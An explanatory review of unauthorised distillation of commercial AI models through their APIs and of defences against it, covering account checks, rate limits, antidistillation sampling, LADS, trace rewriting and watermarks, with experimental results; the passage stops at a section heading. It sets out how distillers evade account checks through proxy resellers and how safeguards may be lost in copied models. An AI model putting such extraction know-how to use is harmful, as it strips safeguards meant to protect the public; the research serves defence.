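# Defences against distilling AI models from their outputs, and what they cost safety

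## How a model can be copied from its outputs

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It also works on somebody else's model, since anyone who can put questions to a model and keep the answers can train a student on them.

Copying a model from its outputs is a problem for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which spend enormous sums building strong models and then sell access to them. These companies, called providers, keep their models on their own computers. Customers' software sends requests and receives outputs through an interface called an API, so customers get the outputs they pay for but never the model itself. Providers' terms of use commonly forbid customers to train competing models on those outputs. Doing so anyway is unauthorised distillation,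 which companies and governments also call "illicit" or "adversarial" distillation, or a "distillation attack". To enforce the terms, providers check and ban accounts, limit usage, hide part of what the model writes, and alter or mark the rest. People disagree about how well these defences work, and about whether their benefits outweigh the drawbacks for paying customers, for outside researchers who study the safety of models, and for relations between the United States and China. Much of the evidence comes from companies and governments with a stake in the answer.

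### How the training works

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

To distil such a model, a distiller gathers prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the responses. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe what typically comes next, which is supervised training on the resulting pairs. The student processes a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's response, and assigns a probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote next. The training procedure then shifts the student's weights so that this probability goes up. Over a whole response, training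 reduces the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log p_S(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where the *x*'s are the tokens of the prompt and response, the sum runs over the response, and *p_S* is the student's probability. After enough pairs the student answers new prompts somewhat as the teacher would. Nothing here requires the teacher's weights, code or original training data.

The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who had a richer signal to work with than text. They treated a model's knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of a different size could therefore take over. Their students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still far larger than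 the chance of its being a carrot, and the difference carries information about how the teacher generalises. To make the small probabilities count in training, Hinton and his co-authors divided the network's raw scores *z* by a "temperature" *T* before converting them to probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher *T* flattens the distribution and brings up the unlikely answers.

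On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one setting to correct its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

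Plain text omits most of this information, because each token shows only which option was sampled and not how likely the others were. Many APIs once returned token probabilities alongside the text, but Libon and colleagues note that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build open models, concludes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through today's APIs. Lambert thinks "training on synthetic data" better describes what people now call distillation.

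Reasoning traces make up for some of the loss. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that many recent models write before their final answer. If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is a single number, a student trained on only that number has a few tokens to imitate and no hint of the method. A trace may run to thousands of tokens and show how the teacher broke the problem up, which approaches failed and how it checked the result. Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, written later in 2026, judges that data without the reasoning tokens would be "very hard to train on". Providers have drawn the same conclusion, and several now show customers a shortened version of the trace, called a reasoning summary, instead.

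Even with traces, the copy is partial. Lambert describes supervised training on a teacher's outputs as the start of a long process, in which developers generate and filter more data and then run extensive reinforcement learning (RL), where a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Smaller models sometimes teach better, and groups that publish their training recipes have struggled to switch to the strongest ones. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that outputs from leading models give a student an efficient start in reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese companies' progress.

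A joint cybersecurity advisory from three US security agencies takes the opposite view, calling distillation the "critical core" of those companies' model development (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the collection, which is weak evidence about how much the student models gained. Lambert argues from experience of training models, though not these ones.

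### Ordinary uses, and two things that are not distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, lists the usual reasons for it in its *Issue Brief* (2026): a small student costs less to run, responds faster, can fit on a phone and can specialise in one job. With such a use in mind, Hinton and his co-authors compressed ten speech-recognition models into one and kept more than 80% of the gain in accuracy that the ten had over a single model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI sells distillation as a service within its API. Lambert believes that one version of Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, overtook the released version of the larger Claude Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from internal versions of Opus.

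Distillation works the same way whether or not the provider permits it, which makes unauthorised distillation harder to detect. A teacher preparing a class and a company building a training set could send the same request to explain a proof step by step.

Stealing a model's weights is different from distillation. A thief who breaks into a provider's servers and takes the weights has the exact model and can run it without any training. Securing the servers doesn't prevent distillation, because the distiller gets the model's outputs as a customer. Savani and their co-authors also distinguish distillation from attacks that work out a model's weights by querying it, which don't involve a student model either. The terms are easy to confuse, because some American lawmakers use "model extraction" to mean distillation.

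Using a strong model as a grader for RL is closer to distillation, and some sources count it as such. The student writes its own attempts and the strong model scores them, so the student learns which attempts were good without imitating the strong model's text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used Claude models in this way. Lambert doubts that this gave DeepSeek much, because the number of exchanges was small, grading by models is messy, and the strongest models cost too much to use as graders at scale. The distinction matters for defences because rewording an output may make its text less useful to imitate without making a score of seven out of ten any less useful. If the distiller asks the grader to explain its scores and trains the student on the explanations, however, that is distillation, and the Frontier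 Model Forum lists it among the common methods.

### From Alpaca to DeepSeek-R1

For some years after 2015, developers mainly distilled their own models. In March 2023, a Stanford team gave an early demonstration that distillation also worked, and cheaply, through a commercial API (*Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more for under $500. They then trained a small model from Meta, LLaMA 7B, on the results, which took three hours and cost under $100. In blind comparisons on everyday requests such as writing emails, the newly trained model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

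Five of the student authors did the judging, and the test covered single requests rather than long conversations or hard reasoning, so the near-tie did not show that $600 was enough to copy all the abilities of OpenAI's model. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca stated falsehoods more readily than its teacher, though it had picked up the teacher's style, including its short answers. They limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models. Researchers argued about that clause for a while, then became less worried about it. As of February 2026, according to Interconnects, no provider had taken action against any of the smaller model builders.

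The argument returned on a much larger scale in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that anyone could download, run and alter. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 and, according to DeepSeek, cost a fraction as much. OpenAI said it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). Others found the complaint somewhat ironic, because news publishers and authors were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission.

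In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reports that it first trained a version called R1-Zero by RL alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. The model attempted each question 16 times. Simple rules scored each attempt on its final answer and format, and training made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. During training, the model's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added supervised training, beginning with thousands of sample reasoning traces. The company also disclosed that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said the inclusion was unintentional.

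DeepSeek later told referees for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. One referee, Lewis Tunstall, said he could not be certain of this, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the training method was good enough to work without those examples. DeepSeek has not published its training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, which reported the exchange.

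The American agencies asserted in September 2026 that DeepSeek had trained both R1 and its V3 model on American models' outputs. The models they list include GPT-4o, which was available before R1 was released, but also GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1, so DeepSeek could only have used them to train later versions. There is still little public evidence for or against the claim about the original R1.

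### Where a provider can intervene

A distiller needs an account, a large number of answers, answers worth learning from, and time to use them before anyone objects. A provider can interfere with each of these:

- Who gets an account. Providers can verify identities and refuse whole regions. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and in February 2026 it said it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often used. Distillers can get round such checks with a proxy service, a reseller that passes customers' requests through accounts of its own.
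- How much an account may ask. Quotas and rate limits cap the number of requests. Libon and colleagues separate this from the number of distinct prompts a distiller has, because good prompts are costly to produce and a distiller may want several answers to the same one. Limits on single accounts achieve little unless the provider can also tell which accounts belong together.
- What the output contains. A provider can withhold token probabilities, replace traces with summaries, or stop customers from writing the opening words of the model's response. It can also change the wording itself so that the text teaches a student less while staying useful to a reader, which is called output perturbation. The antidistillation sampling of Savani and colleagues does this by favouring tokens that it predicts will harm a student.
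- What mark the output carries. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text that lets someone recognise it later. If a trace of the teacher's outputs is still detectable in a student trained on them, it serves as a model fingerprint. Marks do not stop anyone from training; they supply evidence afterwards.
- What happens after detection. The provider can ban the accounts, warn other companies, go to court or ask a government to act. It can also keep serving the suspect and quietly make the answers worse, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a version of this.

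Much of this depends on identifying the distiller, which is rarely possible from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. How strong a defence looks also depends on who the distiller is. A quota that stops a graduate student with one credit card may not stop a company that buys access through a reseller with thousands of accounts.

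### Three different aims

Providers and governments give several reasons for wanting these defences, often together. The commercial reason, according to Savani et al., is that publishing reasoning traces gives away intellectual property and lets competitors copy a model cheaply. Others want to protect national advantage. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines American export controls on advanced chips, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites a bill that calls the practice a threat to US national security and foreign policy interests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that bill unanimously in April 2026.

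The remaining aim is to keep dangerous capabilities behind safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with serious harm. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives as its first reason for concern that companies have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. Experiments can test whether safeguards survive copying. But the companies that raise this concern about safeguards also profit from the defences, so it is worth asking which of the aims any result serves.

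A defence can easily serve one of three aims, the provider's income, national advantage or public safety, without serving the others. If a defence sets a rival back by six months, the provider may earn a great deal in that time, because customers pay for the best model available. The delay does much less for safety unless somebody uses the time, for instance to repair vulnerable software before a model that can exploit it becomes free to download. A ban on Chinese customers may serve national advantage while an American start-up distils the same model and undercuts the provider. If that start-up kept safeguards as strong as the original's, the provider would lose money but the public would be no less safe. A watermark might help the provider win damages in court, but the court cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

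## What theory says about protecting an output the customer can read

A provider that alters its outputs doesn't need to identify which customers are distillers, because it protects every answer. The main objection is that any change that makes an answer less useful for training a student model also makes it less useful to the customer. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, calls this a "dual-use dilemma". Nobody has formally proved the objection, and it is much more convincing for some requests than for others.

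### The dual-use argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A customer needs the content of an answer.
2. A student learns from that content.
3. So a provider that removes what teaches the student also removes what serves the customer.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to prove a theorem, which could come from a researcher or a distiller. If the provider leaves out steps, the proof becomes worse training data for the distiller but is also incomplete for the researcher.

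How much content a customer needs depends on the request. A mathematician who asks for a full proof needs every step, but someone who asks for the value of an integral may need only the number, and a model learns very little from training on that. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It solved 3.4% of the test problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning text from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The argument therefore matters mainly when the customer wants the working.

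Jiang's experiments support the premise that students learn from an answer's content rather than its wording. Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, and the student then solved 67.8% of a set of competition maths problems. When another model first paraphrased every answer as freely as it could, the student solved 69.4%. Jiang concludes that a rewrite that preserves an answer's correctness and meaning seems to preserve its training value too, but stresses that this is an observation, not a proof that it must. The teacher and student both came from the Qwen family, and other pairs might be more sensitive to wording.

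Removing content did hurt the student, whose maths score fell to 31.4% when Jiang stripped out the reasoning and left only final answers. The teacher's own score, marked on the stripped answers, fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, and Jiang takes this to mean that the defence hurts customers as much as distillers. But the stripping happens after the teacher has finished its working, so a correct final answer should still be there to mark. A fall this large suggests that the procedure lost many of the answers too, in which case the student also had worse training data than the defence requires. A provider that hid the working more carefully would keep the accuracy, but its customers would lose the ability to follow and check the answer, which is all the mathematician is buying.

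Stripping the explanations from computer code didn't hurt the student, which passed 93.9% of a set of programming problems with the defence and 91.5% without it. Jiang attributes this to the fact that a program already contains its own reasoning. A full proof is similar, since the customer asked for almost everything in it.

### Two replies

The conclusion follows only if the customer and the student model need the same content, and they may not. For example, a finished proof leaves out most of the work of finding it. A mathematician can check the proof without seeing the failed attempts, but a student model learning to find proofs may benefit from seeing where the teacher model changed its approach.

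Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, build a defence on this difference. Earlier research had found that a few sentences in a reasoning trace strongly influence the rest. Hartman and colleagues delete the influential sentences that make plans, express doubt ("Wait, I made a mistake") or check earlier work before touching any calculations or facts. They report that students trained on the shortened traces do worse, while the teacher's final answers stay the same. Their direct evidence that students pick up on these sentences is modest. The teacher and student already largely agreed on which sentences in a maths trace were most influential, and distillation raised the correlation between their rankings from 0.70 to 0.78.

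Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider can get much protection this way. If the released text keeps the meaning of the hidden reasoning, another model can approximate the missing parts. The approximation only has to help the student solve some problems it couldn't solve before, because later RL can make those successes more reliable. A provider could remove more of the meaning, but the researchers expect customers to prefer a rival's model that is less protected and easier to use.

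They make an exception for defences that cover a single dangerous subject. For example, the safeguards against answering cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reportedly blocked a rival's attempt to distil the model's hacking abilities. The dual-use argument still applies, since honest security researchers lose the answers too, but the provider has decided that the loss is worth it.

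The other reply is that a provider can consider related requests together. Javaheri and colleagues distinguish response-level defences, which apply to one answer at a time, from batch-level defences, which act on a set of related requests. A mathematician might ask for twenty proofs in a week, while a distiller may want tens of thousands. Even if one proof is equally useful to both, no ordinary customer needs the whole collection. The provider still has to link requests that a distiller spreads over many accounts. A batch-level defence that managed this could also catch people who use a model as a grader for RL.

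### Removing context from token scores

The dual-use argument has least force for information that customers never read. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, try to protect the scores that a teacher gives to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. Let *X* be the text so far (the query and the response up to this point), *Y* the correct next token and *Z* the teacher's scores. Their measure of what the scores can teach is the conditional mutual information

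$$I(X;Z \mid Y) = H(X \mid Y) - H(X \mid Z, Y)$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose someone already knows the correct next token. The formula gives the amount by which seeing the scores would reduce that person's uncertainty about the text that came before. The word "even" can come next in a proof about integers or in one about functions, for example, and the runners-up will differ between the two. If the teacher put all its probability on the correct token, the measure would be zero, and a student would learn only what it could learn from the correct text.

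The defence multiplies the scores by a matrix *M*, and Fang and colleagues prove that

$$I(X;MZ \mid Y) \le I(X;Z \mid Y)$$

The inequality means that processing the scores can't add information about the text. They call such transformations "universally beneficial", which is stronger than the inequality supports, because its two sides can be equal. The sides are equal whenever *M* is invertible, since anyone who knew *M* could undo the multiplication. The matrix they train will normally be invertible, because it is an identity matrix plus a low-rank correction.

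Any protection must therefore come from how Fang and colleagues train *M*. The training keeps the correct token's score high and changes the direction of the update that a stand-in student would make. They acknowledge that they have no proof that changing the update's direction lowers the mutual information. The defence lowered the teacher's score on a set of hard maths problems from 53.8% to 50.4%. The score of a 3-billion-parameter student distilled in the standard way fell from 50.8% to 44.0%, below the 49.4% it reached without a teacher. On GSM8K, the same student lost only 1.4 points and still did better than it had without a teacher.

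This defence largely avoids the dual-use argument because a mathematician reads the proof, not the scores. For the same reason, it does little about the distillation that providers now complain about. Distillers now mostly have to work from plain text, which is already close to the case where the measure is zero, and they train on it successfully.

### Making many accounts worth less than they seem

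Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a batch-level defence (LADS) that doesn't require the provider to know which accounts belong together. It relies on the random numbers the software uses to choose tokens. Given the same prompt and random numbers, a model writes the same text.

Under LADS, the provider sorts prompts into topics and counts each account's questions on each topic. A secret function turns the topic and the count into the random numbers used to generate the response. If two accounts each send their third question about prime numbers, both responses use the same random numbers, so similar questions tend to get similar answers. A distiller who uses fifty accounts to request the same proof, hoping for different versions, may get nearly identical ones.

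"Lossless" has an exact meaning here, and it applies to each account on its own:

- Every response follows the same probability distribution as it would without the defence.
- Successive responses to the same account are independent of one another.

A mathematician who asks for a proof three times therefore gets three independent attempts, each as good on average as the model's usual work. The guarantee doesn't cover people who pool or compare their answers. If ten members of a mathematics department ask for the same proof from separate accounts, they may all receive the same mistake and take the agreement as confirmation. Diao and colleagues note that academics who run large evaluations from many accounts would get less varied outputs, and recommend that providers offer them separate access.

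Their proof starts with a simplified case that has no prompts. A distiller has *K* accounts and makes *T* requests from each. Under LADS, all the accounts get the same first output, the same second output and so on, so the *KT* outputs include only *T* different ones. Learning theory gives an upper bound on the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data, which typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for *n* independent examples. The bound therefore scales as $1/\sqrt{KT}$ with ordinary sampling and $1/\sqrt{T}$ with LADS. With fifty accounts, the LADS bound is about seven times looser.

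When prompts vary, the rate becomes $1/\sqrt{NT}$, where *N* is the number of topics that the distiller's prompts fall into. There is also an error term that grows with the differences between prompts on the same topic. The defence helps substantially only if *N* is much smaller than *K*, so it suits a distiller who is after one narrow skill. The theorem also assumes that:

- every prompt lands in the right topic, and the requests are spread evenly over topics and counts;
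- the distiller draws prompts at random and doesn't arrange them to get round the topic boundaries;
- similar prompts with the same random numbers produce similar outputs;
- the provider's key stays secret, and the numbers it generates are as good as random.

The assumption about similar outputs is doubtful for text, where changing one word near the start of a proof can change the rest of it. The results are also upper bounds, so a looser bound allows for a worse student but doesn't guarantee one, although Diao and colleagues cite classical results showing that bounds of this form are tight up to a constant.

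In the LADS experiments, ordinary distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's GSM8K score from 43.6% to 73.4%, while distillation under LADS raised it to 62.7%. Across five combinations of student and test, students kept between 56% and 81% of the usual gain. The set-up favoured the defence because the training data contained ten versions of each problem, which shared random numbers turn into near-duplicates. The defence would reduce the gain much less for a distiller with ten times as many different problems.

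In a test with image models, the protection depended heavily on the strength of the link between accounts. On a standard measure where lower is better, the student scored 8.5 without the defence and 29.8 when accounts shared all their random noise. When accounts shared 70% of their noise and the provider sorted 70% of requests correctly, the student scored 9.2, so the defence gave hardly any protection.

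### Distillation as a game

A distiller can also respond to a defence. *DOGe* (2025) describes the situation as a leader-follower game, in which the provider chooses how to alter its outputs and the distiller then trains the best student it can. Allouah and colleagues make such a game easier to analyse by giving each response *y* to a prompt *x* a value *v(x, y)*, meaning how much it would help a student. The provider tries to minimise the average value that the distiller can obtain:

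$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}} \; \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)]$$

Here π_rel is the altered model that the provider releases, and π_eff is the mix of responses that the student effectively trains on after the distiller gives some more weight than others. The provider can move at most a distance ε from its original model, π_ref, and the distiller can move at most a distance ρ from π_rel. Both distances are Kullback-Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A passive distiller, who gives every response equal weight, has ρ = 0.

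For a fixed *v*, each side's best response has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\, e^{\eta v} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{rel}}^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\lambda v}$$

The distiller gives more weight to instructive responses, and the provider makes them rarer. The budgets determine the strengths η and λ. Allouah and colleagues also prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies if the number of possible prompts and outputs is finite. The proof doesn't show how much the best defence would achieve, and the theory doesn't specify how to measure *v*.

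One way to measure it is by the effect on a student's training updates, which leads to the rule that ADS approximates. Another way, which takes less computation, is to compare how probable a response is under the teacher and under a small stand-in student. This leads to a defence called Product-of-Experts (PoE), which blends the two models' predictions at every token. PoE could cause problems for the mathematician because it suppresses steps that the teacher would write and a weaker model would not, and one of those may be the idea that makes the proof work. The budget ε limits how far the outputs move, but doesn't directly limit the harm to a reader. Hartman and colleagues set up a similar game that limits how easily a distiller can detect the changes, since a distiller could otherwise filter out the altered text.

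Allouah and colleagues tested both defences with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The adaptive student in their GSM8K results received the same responses as the passive one but gave more weight to the useful ones:

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
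| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS looks effective against the passive student, which loses 23 points while the teacher loses 5. Against the adaptive student, each side loses about 5 points, much as one would expect from the dual-use argument. PoE does slightly better while adding about half as much computing time as ADS, or less, and an AI judge rated its reasoning as easier to check. On a harder set of problems, the trade-off was more favourable to the provider, as ADS lowered the teacher's score by less than 1 point and the adaptive student's by about 2. But that student solved only 15% of the problems even without a defence, so there was little to protect.

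These figures are a lower bound on what a distiller could recover, because the adaptive student only reweighted responses it already had. A distiller who could make more requests could also replace poor responses.

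## Experiments that alter outputs to spoil them for training

Most experiments on output perturbation either use antidistillation sampling (ADS) or compare a newer method with it. Savani and colleagues presented ADS at NeurIPS in 2025. Other groups have since rerun it on similar small models and got quite different results.

### How ADS chooses a word

The provider can't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. It also chooses an ability to protect and collects solved problems that test that ability. Let ℓ be the proxy's error on those problems, which is higher when the proxy assigns a lower probability to the correct solutions. Before the teacher writes each token, the provider wants to know how much ℓ would rise if the proxy trained on each candidate token.

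Working this out directly would take a separate training step and a separate test for every token in the vocabulary, and the provider would have to repeat all of it for every token of the answer. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a very small training step on a candidate *x*, the rise in ℓ is proportional to

$$\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla \log p_P(x) \rangle$$

Here θ_P is the proxy's weights, and p_P(x) is the probability the proxy gives to *x*. The gradient ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises a quantity fastest. Swapping the two terms doesn't change the result, so the formula also gives the rate at which log p_P(x) changes as the weights move in the direction that makes the proxy worse. The provider can therefore make one slightly worse copy of the proxy in advance. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training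 on that token should make the proxy worse.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Before serving any customers, compute *g* = ∇ℓ(θ_P) and save a second copy of the proxy with weights θ_P + ε*g*, where ε is a small number.
2. At each token, run the teacher and both copies of the proxy on the text so far.
3. Estimate the harm that each candidate would do:

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p_P(x;\, \theta_P + \varepsilon g) - \log p_P(x;\, \theta_P)}{\varepsilon}$$

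4. Draw the next token from the teacher's probabilities p_T, adjusted in favour of harmful tokens:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda \hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

The temperature τ works as in ordinary sampling, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0, the teacher generates text as usual.

Suppose the teacher has written "Half of 100 is" and only three tokens can follow. The example below uses invented numbers, with ε = 0.01 and τ = 1.

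| Candidate | Teacher | Proxy | Worse copy of proxy | Estimated harm | Chance at λ = 0.2 | Chance at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "50" | 70% | 50% | 49.0% | −2.0 | 51% | 31% |
| "fifty" | 25% | 40% | 40.6% | +1.5 | 37% | 45% |
| "maybe" | 5% | 10% | 10.4% | +3.9 | 12% | 24% |

For "maybe", the estimated harm is (ln 0.104 − ln 0.100) / 0.01, or about 3.9. At λ = 0.2 the token's weight is 0.05 × exp(0.2 × 3.9), or 0.109, and dividing by the sum of the three weights gives 12%. The teacher still usually writes "50" at this strength. At λ = 0.4 the most likely token is "fifty", which does the reader no harm, but the teacher writes "maybe" about one time in four and has to continue from it. A trace contains hundreds of such choices, so their effects accumulate and the teacher starts to get answers wrong.

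The estimate covers only the effect of one token on the proxy after one tiny training step. A real student trains on thousands of traces and may have a different design, so only experiments can show whether the harm carries over to it.

### What ADS costs the teacher

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They tested on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. For comparison, they raised the teacher's temperature, which makes its text more random and so worse to learn from. Raising the temperature pushed the student below its score before distillation only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%, while ADS did so with the teacher at 70%. Savani and colleagues don't say which test these two figures come from, but the figures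 fit GSM8K, since the same teacher solved only 55% to 60% of MATH without any defence in later reruns.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues reran ADS with the same teacher and student for *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026). Without a defence, the teacher solved 89.4% of GSM8K, and distillation raised the student from 43.5% to 57.5%. A weak setting of ADS left the teacher at 89.2% but gave no protection, as the student reached 60.5%. The student fell below its starting score, to 40.4%, only when ADS cut the teacher to 66.3%. This roughly confirms the original result. ADS was still clearly better than adding random noise with a high sampling temperature, which cut the teacher to 59.8% and left the student at 56.1%.

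The reruns gave different results at milder settings, which a provider would be more likely to use. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, a passive student lost 23 points when the teacher lost 5. In this rerun, the student lost about 1 point when the teacher lost the same amount. The two groups used different settings and training recipes, and a provider would have little basis for predicting which result it would get.

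Accuracy also doesn't measure much of the damage to the text. Savani and colleagues published sample traces, and one from a setting where the teacher scored 82% reads almost normally. In another, from a setting with 71% accuracy, the teacher repeats the word "fiber", declines to discuss painting prices, and then correctly solves the problem about painting prices. At 28%, the traces are mostly fragments in English and Chinese. The published summary of an April 2025 talk on ADS by Zico Kolter, a co-author of Savani's, calls the loss of quality "only a moderate reduction". That seems fair for the first trace but not for the others.

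Dao and colleagues saw ADS traces drift into other languages on English questions. One trace gave a correct solution, then repeated Chinese characters about 900 times. They call this "anti-distillation hacking", because the teacher keeps its score by getting the final answer right while its reasoning becomes incoherent. On MATH, at one fairly strong setting, Hartman and colleagues found that repetition made up 41% of the tokens and that 88% of traces hit the length limit before finishing, compared with 51% without the defence.

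The usual scoring method hides some of this. Experimenters add the start of a final-answer line to whatever the teacher has written and let the teacher fill in the answer. A teacher can therefore be marked correct even when no customer could follow its trace, so "teacher accuracy" in this field tells readers little about the value of the working.

ADS is also slow. In a test by Dao and colleagues on one graphics processor, it took 89 seconds on a batch that took the undefended teacher 26 seconds, and it used nearly twice the memory. Part of the delay comes from running the proxy. The rest comes from longer outputs, as their throughput figures imply that the ADS teacher generated about twice as many tokens.

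### Rewriting a finished trace

A provider can instead let the teacher model generate its output normally and then have another model rewrite it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects from rewriting than any reported for ADS.

They searched for a good rewriting instruction automatically. One language model proposed instructions, another rewrote 100 GSM8K traces under each, and three small proxy students trained on the results. The search favoured instructions that made the proxies lose the most accuracy. After five rounds, the winner told the rewriter to put the reasoning into formal, highly technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow. (The same paper uses rewriting to plant watermarks.)

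The teacher was the same DeepSeek model as in the ADS experiments, and the rewriter was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 57.7% after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones. A small Qwen student's score fell from 74.9% to 13.6%. On MATH, the Llama student's score fell from 15.4% to 8.2% and the Qwen student's from 44.2% to 13.7%. The teacher seemed to improve by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH.

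The teacher's improvement isn't a benefit of the defence. The rewriter was about 17 times the teacher's size and corrected its mistakes, and a provider that owned such a model could sell that model's answers directly. A company protecting its strongest model has nothing stronger to rewrite with, so the fairer tests are those with a rewriter no larger than the teacher. Ma and colleagues ran two of these on GSM8K with the Llama student:

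- With a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles, the teacher went from 88.8% to 88.1% and the student from 57.7% to 30.2%.
- With gpt-oss-120b in both roles, the teacher went from 93.5% to 93.3% and the student from 54.5% to 19.9%.

These are still the best figures for any method in this section, though every request now needs a second model to process the whole trace.

The score of 8.6% is far below the 43.5% that Dao and colleagues measured for the same Llama model before any distillation, so the rewritten traces appear to have damaged the model rather than just failed to teach it. Training on final answers alone left it at 5.2%. A distiller who tested the student would notice the damage at once, discard the student and still have the original Llama. The provider would have denied the distiller any gain and wasted some of the distiller's money, but would also have revealed that it had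 tampered with the traces.

Even very free paraphrases had no such effect in Jiang's experiments. The most obvious difference is that Jiang's paraphraser was allowed to reorganise the text but not to obscure it, while Ma and colleagues instructed their rewriter to obscure it. Obscure language may not fully explain the effect, though. When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher itself to solve problems in the same dense style, students stayed within 3 points of the undefended result. Ma and colleagues conclude that it matters to write good reasoning first and then degrade it. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, may also not have followed the style instruction very well, which would fit their finding that stronger rewriters protect better.

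Customers would have to read the dense prose too. A Gemini model rated the original traces 4.01 out of 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability, the rewritten ones 3.83 and ADS traces 2.71. But no people rated the traces, and language models cope easily with jargon. A customer checking a school maths problem might give the rewritten traces a lower score, because they were written to be hard for non-specialists to follow.

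### Deleting sentences without leaving a trace

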